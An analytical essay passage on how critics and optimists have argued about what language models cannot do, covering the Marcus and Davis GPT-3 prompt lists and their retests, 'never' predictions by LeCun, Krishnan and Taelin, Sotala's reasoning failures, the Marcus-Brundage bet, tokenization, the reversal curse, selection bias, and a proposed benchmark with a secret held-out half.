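- Whether the harness withholds something the model normally has. The model should take the test with the memory settings its developer sells as well as with a common interface, and the evaluator should read the transcripts for signs of lost information.
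- Whether the budget stopped the run. Scores that still rise with more tokens, actions or money have not reached a plateau. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that. A strict application of the cap would have cut them short.
- Whether the human comparison is fair. People and models should have similar instructions, memory and tools, and the report should distinguish the average person from the median of those who succeeded.
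- Whether the model has practised on the questions. Exposure can hide a real limit by raising scores, so the evaluator needs new private questions that differ from the public ones.

For the last check, the evaluator also has to know whether the private questions are harder or easier than the public ones. ARC Prize's launch paper describes version 3's private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. Until someone settles which is right, a gap between a model's public and semi-private scores could reflect either practice or a difference in difficulty.

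## Lists of tasks models cannot do: their record and what each side infers

A benchmark takes months to build, so critics of language models have often argued from a short list of easy questions that a model got wrong. Their opponents then ask the next model the same questions and report that it answers them correctly. Both sides have been doing this since 2020, long enough to compare the predictions with what happened.

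### The GPT-3 prompts and their retests

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. One described two trophies on a table and then another being added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. GPT-3 came out later that year and did better, so in August Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published new failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

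In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had first tried the prompts on a game powered by GPT-3, dropped the ones it handled well and kept no record of them. They strongly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress.

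Two years later, people on both sides used the list for that purpose. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave an improved GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning their whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported GPT-4's results on Alexander's 15 prompts.

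| Prompts | Model | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 had failed | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | Same | 5 to 7 right |
| Six that GPT-3 had failed | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | Same | 4.5 right |
| The whole GPT-3 list, without repeats (80) | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | Same, apart from corrected misspellings | 50% right, compared with 45% in 2020 |
| The nine and the six together | GPT-4, 2023 | Same, after a request for short answers | All 15 right |

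The second and third rows seem to contradict each other, since they concern the same list and almost the same model. Davis and Marcus blamed Alexander's choice of prompts. He had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus found both. For instance, if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven frogs on the log. The 2020 model gave that answer, but the 2022 model gave five.

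A further problem is that their records from 2020 show the original GPT-3 already passing two of Alexander's six prompts. They had run most prompts at two randomness settings, and GPT-3 failed these two at only one of the settings. At the other, it suggested taking the dining table apart and gave a sensible reason not to stir lemonade with a cigarette. Alexander counted both among his four clear repairs.

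The rerun may understate progress. In 2020, Marcus and Davis did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 they marked at least one answer as flawed for doing so. They also marked a sensible answer about soup as a failure because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork if there were no spoons. With 80 tests, the 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction, so the comparison could miss a substantial gain.

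The prompts had been on the web since 2020, so a later model could have seen them in training. Alexander checked for this by trying a similar question for each prompt, and concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples. The suspicion is stronger for GPT-4, but one commenter on the 2023 post had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web pages contained GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. An earlier post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, had reworded Marcus's GPT-2 examples as questions for the physicist Stephen Hawking, and reported that GPT-3 handled them all well. These checks are few and informal, but none suggests that the models had memorised the answers.

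Some of the original failures were also caused by the wording of the prompts. The improved GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus's scoring would count as wrong. Alexander replied that Americans rarely announce that they speak English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

### Predictions with the word "never"

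Marcus listed what models of the time got wrong, while others predicted that no later model would do better. In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He thought no text explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

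People asked the question in their own words, so the models are unlikely to have copied an answer, although transcripts of the interview did add some text on the subject. The result is more informative because LeCun had given a reason as well as an example. It shows that text contains enough to answer this question, but not that text contains everything a person knows about how objects behave.

Rohit Krishnan's essay *What can LLMs never do?* (April 2024) gives a longer list. It reports that the best models failed at Wordle, sudoku, filling small grids with words, and Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model on simpler, one-dimensional systems of this kind. It learned them for rows of 32 cells but failed on rows of 64 or 96. He also trained small transformers from scratch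 on the Game of Life, without success.

Krishnan blamed the architecture, arguing that a model which produces one token at a time cannot go back and loses track of what to focus on, which he called goal drift. He also allowed that failures which seem to come from how models are built often come from gaps in their training. The Game of Life turned out to be one of these. Each new cell depends on only nine old ones, so a shallow circuit can compute the whole next grid, and no theorem about single forward passes rules this out. Three months after the essay, another programmer published a transformer that computed the next grid with a single attention layer.

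*Probing AI’s limits*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes a harder test on one-dimensional systems. Mikhail Burtsev trained transformers on many systems with randomly generated rules, then showed them the first ten rows of new systems. The transformers predicted the next row with 96% accuracy, so they must have worked out much of each new rule from those ten rows. If 96% is the accuracy per cell and the errors were independent, they would have predicted every cell of a 20-cell row correctly only about 44% of the time.

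Negative results from home-made experiments can be misleading. By Krishnan's own account, his small transformer could not learn even a very simple equation until he added tokens to mark where each example started and stopped. The Wordle item is hard to judge because the essay specifies neither the number of games nor a success rate, so no later result would clearly refute it.

The essay also describes the prediction of this kind that failed fastest. In April 2024, the software engineer Victor Taelin said that GPT models would never solve his "A::B problem", a small puzzle about rewriting strings of symbols. He offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong, and someone claimed the prize within a day. The prize evidently led people to search much more thoroughly for a good prompt than Taelin had.

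In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan (2025) softened his earlier diagnosis. He now thought that reasoning lets models correct some of the wrong patterns they have learned, but that the same kind of failure remains. He wrote that more training can fix these problems, but that it is "a little whack-a-mole".

### Sliding tiles and wandering objects

The writer Kaj Sotala collected failures of early reasoning models in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). Unlike LeCun and Taelin, he predicted that developers could easily fix all of these failures.

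Sotala's most detailed example is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. The task is to get from one arrangement to another in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared. When he pointed out a mistake, it replaced the move with another illegal one. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made at least one illegal diagonal move. GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver needed 15.

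Claude could solve the puzzle under other conditions. When Sotala first asked how to approach such problems in general, it described a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the puzzle in his next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. By the definition of a capability limit, this success shows that the puzzle is within the model's limit for any budget that includes running code. It does not explain why the model did not think of the method without the hint.

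The rest of the list is more varied:

- OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy within one conversation, even when its opponent encouraged it to try something new.
- Several models could not consistently ask only one question at a time when acting as a coach. GPT-4.5 managed it in one brief test.
- In a story that Claude was helping to write, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, then touched the object in her pocket later in the scene.
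- On ten private logic puzzles that someone else had written, DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini solved three.

Most items on the list are single conversations with models that developers have since replaced. A fair retest would need the original conversations and a rule for how many attempts to allow, but nobody has specified either for most items.

### The bet on ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on a list of ten tasks fixed in advance. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Two tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives. Five others are to write biographies without invented facts, write legal briefs without invented cases, learn almost any new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines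 of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

The bet is still open. The threshold matters as much as the tasks, because Brundage would lose even if a system did the first seven perfectly. He needs at least one of the three hardest tasks, so Marcus could win even if almost everything the other side expects came true. ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the video game task, but the benchmark's games are much smaller than commercial ones.

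### Counting the letters in a word

In 2024, many people noticed that leading chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", giving two instead of three. This became a popular example of a task that a child can do but a model cannot. The error has an unusually clear explanation.

The network receives a number for each token, or piece of text, instead of the letters. One of OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", each with its own number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's. A model can count them reliably only if it has learned how the token is spelled, and people seldom write out the spelling of tokens.

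If this explanation is right, the task should become easier when the letters are visible. If the model first writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter usually becomes a separate token, and the model only has to count the r's. A one-line program also works. The limit therefore applies when the model must answer immediately, and it comes from the way developers encode text. A transformer that read single characters would not have this difficulty.

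Marcus reported that GPT-4 made mistakes about the third word or letter of a sentence. In the discussion under the 2023 post about GPT-4, a commenter replied that the model could correctly give the third digit of the third three-digit prime (the 7 in 107), so it could apparently count to three.

Tokenization does not explain every error of this kind. Another commenter noted that GPT-4 also miscounted words, although spaces separate them. Krishnan had put spaces between the letters in Wordle, and the models still failed. Running the same item with the letters joined and then separated can test whether tokenization is responsible, because only a difference between the two results supports that explanation.

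Skeptics could reply that a person who knew they could not see the letters would spell the word out before answering. A model that can count the letters but does not spell the word out first makes the same mistake Claude made with the sliding puzzle.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is the best-supported item on Krishnan's list. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described it in 2023. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent's name.

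Celebrities are imperfect evidence because the web contains more text about them than about their parents, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts. Each fact was stated in one direction, such as a made-up name followed by a description. When given the description and asked for the name, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

This happens because models learn to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but does little to make his more likely after hers. The weights then hold something closer to a one-way association than a fact the model can look up from either name.

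The difficulty almost disappears if the same sentence is in the prompt. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the model can attend to her name in the prompt and pick out the name next to it, and this works in either direction. The model can therefore reverse the relation, even though it cannot always retrieve the fact when the sentence is absent.

This makes the reversal curse a specific limit of learnability. It applies to facts that appear in the training data in only one direction and that the model has to recall from its weights. Training on reversed copies of the text reduces the curse, and using a search tool avoids it. Krishnan's example, the first woman in space, does not test for the curse in a commercial model. That fact appears on the web in both directions, so a correct answer would not show that the curse had gone.

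### The skeptics' case

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but denied that this was the point. He and Davis had sorted the failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and they thought every kind remained. To show how easily new examples could be found, he described Davis's first attempt at using the prompt "Let's think step by step". Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born.

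On this view, developers fix the failures that people complain about, along with similar ones. A model can pass an old list because its training now covers those cases, and still fail on equally easy questions that nobody has asked yet. One reason to expect this, according to Krishnan, is that many different rules can produce the same data. He cites a study in which models learned to predict planetary orbits from observations by approximation, without finding the law that generates the orbits. Such a model appears correct until it is tested on a case where the approximation and the law give different results.

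Sotala's version is the most careful. He is certain that training on his examples would fix the failures, and he says in advance that later success on them will be "zero evidence" of progress towards general intelligence. His evidence is that a model failed at tasks an elementary schooler could do, despite so much other training. If that training did not carry over to a simple puzzle, he argues, one should doubt that it will carry over to problems that are new to everybody.

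Sotala's rule of counting failures and ignoring successes is reasonable for the examples he published. Suppose a model that generalises badly would fail such a task 90% of the time, and one that generalises well would fail it 30% of the time. A failure then triples the odds that the model generalises badly, and a success should cut them to a seventh. But developers may have since trained on the published examples, in which case either sort of model would pass and success no longer distinguishes them. The rule would not be reasonable for a new task of the same kind that developers had never seen, because success there should still count in full.

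Skeptics can also point to the number of failures. Song, Han and Goodman's 2026 review, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sorts published examples by type of reasoning and type of failure. It distinguishes failures that come from the basic design of language models, those confined to particular applications, and those in which a small change to a question changes the answer. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus presents the review as evidence that even models sold as reasoning systems have major problems, much as he did with Apple's Tower of Hanoi study. He discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a start-up.

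The third type is the most useful to the skeptics, because a model that answers a question correctly and then fails when an irrelevant detail changes probably lacks a general method. But a catalogue of failures cannot show how common they are, and a review relies on studies of the models available at the time. Such a review is therefore better evidence that failures are varied and widespread than that they are permanent.

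One commenter on the GPT-4 post defended skeptics against the complaint that they keep changing the test. The commenter argued that nobody has an exact account of human flexibility, so there is no fixed test for it. On this view, if someone claims that a model has it, critics can fairly check by looking for an important human ability that the model lacks, even if they have to name a different one each time.

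### The optimists' case

Alexander argued mostly from a pattern in which critics name tasks that supposedly require real intelligence, a larger model does them a year or two later, and the critics name slightly harder ones. He added that this does not prove Marcus wrong, since improving a primitive chatbot could also resolve specific complaints without making it intelligent. He claimed that none of the published examples had identified the missing ability.

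In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander asked why Marcus was sure that progress would stop short of human level, when Marcus agreed that each model could solve more problems than the last and could not name any kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. Alexander put the chance that scaling would be enough at close to 50%. A commenter on the GPT-4 post argued that if some class of easy problems will stay hard for models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that models keep failing. François Chollet tried to build such a benchmark with ARC-AGI, and models eventually reached high scores on every version.

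*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives the most balanced version of this case. Around 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher and former skeptic, was confident that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was wrong, and he does not think later skeptics have identified a more reliable limit.

He compares the question to reaching the moon. People have built ever taller towers and then hot air balloons, but physical laws explain why neither can get there. Language models have no equivalent law, he argues, only a series of lines that people believed the models would not cross. He therefore asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific line, and to admit a mistake if a model crosses it. He suggests four candidates:

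- Models cannot learn from a few examples. Carlini considered this partly wrong already because of o3's results on ARC-AGI.
- Models cannot do better than their training data. Researchers had trained models on the chess games of weak players, and the models played better than anyone in those games.
- Models cannot reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. Carlini thought chain of thought had already partly disproved this.
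- Models cannot produce new knowledge. Carlini thought this line might hold, but found it hard to state, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

The fourth line is too vague to be of much use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Someone who had committed to the fourth line could accept this result as new knowledge or call it a new arrangement of known methods, and the wording would not settle which is right.

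The third line is different. Carlini's claim that no law supports such lines is too broad if it includes mathematical ones, because the theorems about a single forward pass still hold. But he is right that nobody has a comparable theorem for a model that can write at length and use tools.

The record also does not fully support the title of Alexander's first post, which credits size with solving the flubs. Marcus had offered a bet about a GPT-4 with basically the same architecture and more data. Later models were also trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and many can run programs. Their successes are evidence against the claim that systems built on language models could never do these tasks, but they do not show that size alone was enough. Alexander gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without any further change of approach.

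### Who has the burden of proof

Carlini then doubts his own argument. If he claimed that he could build a magic box that does everything a human can, only better, he would have to show that it was possible, not just that nobody had proved it impossible. Most people, including those who expect AGI soon, think language models still have a long way to go. Although the models have crossed several lines, a larger obstacle could still lie ahead. Developers could also run out of data, computing power or money. Carlini notes that the United States put people on the moon within a decade or so of founding NASA, then cut the funding and did not go back for half a century.

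On the other hand, he thinks that a long trend changes what one can reasonably ask. If somebody has shown that performance improves over six orders of magnitude of scale and predicts three more, perhaps the doubter has to explain why the trend will stop. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will get in the way, but admits that he has no idea what. He ends up uncertain, and regards both AGI within three years and a plateau for the next five as possible. (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, which he disclosed.)

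Part of the difficulty is that people apply the same burden of proof to different claims. "Models will never do this" requires a theorem or something close to one, because it covers future models too. "Models will do this by 2028" requires a trend and a reason to expect it to continue. "This model is unreliable at this task" requires only a decent sample of the model's answers. Marcus has good evidence for the third kind of claim and Alexander has some for the second, but neither can support the first by pointing out that the other has failed to prove his case.

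### How selection favours both sides

Critics can try as many prompts as they like and publish the failures. If a model answers 99% of easy questions correctly, someone who tries 500 in a day will find about five embarrassing mistakes, which is enough for an article. Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many problems. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) states that his examples are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentions about ten correct answers that he left out. Few lists include such a note. Marcus had a reason for using small samples, since OpenAI had not given him access to GPT-3 and he depended on other people to run his prompts.

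Optimists benefit from the opposite selection. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly each time it is asked. If someone collects the roughly 40 questions it gets wrong and asks them again, it will get about 24 right, even though the model has not changed. Memory of past predictions has a similar bias. People remember a prediction of failure when a model later succeeds, because that makes news, and tend to forget the ones that still hold. They also forget predictions of success that failed. Carlini quotes one from the 1970s, in which Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

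Neither bias affects the failure rate on questions chosen without looking at the model's answers, but none of the lists measures that rate. Marcus came close to saying that it was the right measure when he conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt.

### A list that could decide something

The two sides predict different results when a new model is tested on both published questions and equally easy ones that its developer has never seen. If repairs are local, the model should do well on the published questions and much worse on the unseen ones, whereas if models are learning general methods, it should do about equally well on both. A useful list would measure the difference between the two scores.

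Researchers compiling a list could begin by inventing 40 types of easy task without trying any of them on a model. They would publish half and keep the other half secret, with 50 variants of each type. Variants can be easy to make. In Sotala's sliding puzzle, for example, six different pieces fit on nine squares in 60,480 ways, and a program can find the shortest solution. The secret half has to contain different kinds of task, not just new positions of the same puzzle, because a developer could train on sliding puzzles in general. Having many types is also better than having many variants of a few, because a model that fails one variant will often fail the others for the same reason.

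The researchers fix every prompt and its scoring rule in advance, and do not rewrite an item because a model misread it. They can include several phrasings of each question from the start, which would have exposed the problem with Trenton.

Sending a question to a commercial model reveals it to the developer, so each round of testing has to use a new part of the secret half of the questions. That part then joins the published half.

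The budget is stated in advance because Claude fails the sliding puzzle under one budget and passes it under another, and the two sides would otherwise argue about which result counts. The simplest solution is to test every model both with and without tools.

Calling a task easy is a claim about people that needs to be checked. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, but one child is too small a sample for a baseline. Testing a sample of adults with the same instructions and time would show whether a score of 90% is poor or normal.

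With a deadline, both sides write down the scores they expect by a certain date and what they would conclude if they were wrong. Alexander did the first half of this in 2022, when he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old.

Existing bets have some of these features. Alexander and a reader called Vitor agreed on five exact prompts for image generators, ten images per prompt and a date three years away, and a model met the standard in 2025. The exact terms made the outcome clear, but the prompts were public throughout, so the result is weak evidence of how models handle unseen prompts. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a deadline and a threshold, but it needs judges to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.

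If the model matched people on the published half and fell 30 points behind them on the secret half, the skeptics would have much better evidence than any list has provided so far. If the two scores stayed close through several rounds, the skeptics would have to give up the claim that repairs are local, at least for tasks of this length and difficulty. If the model did badly on both halves, the result would support neither account, because there would have been no repairs to explain.
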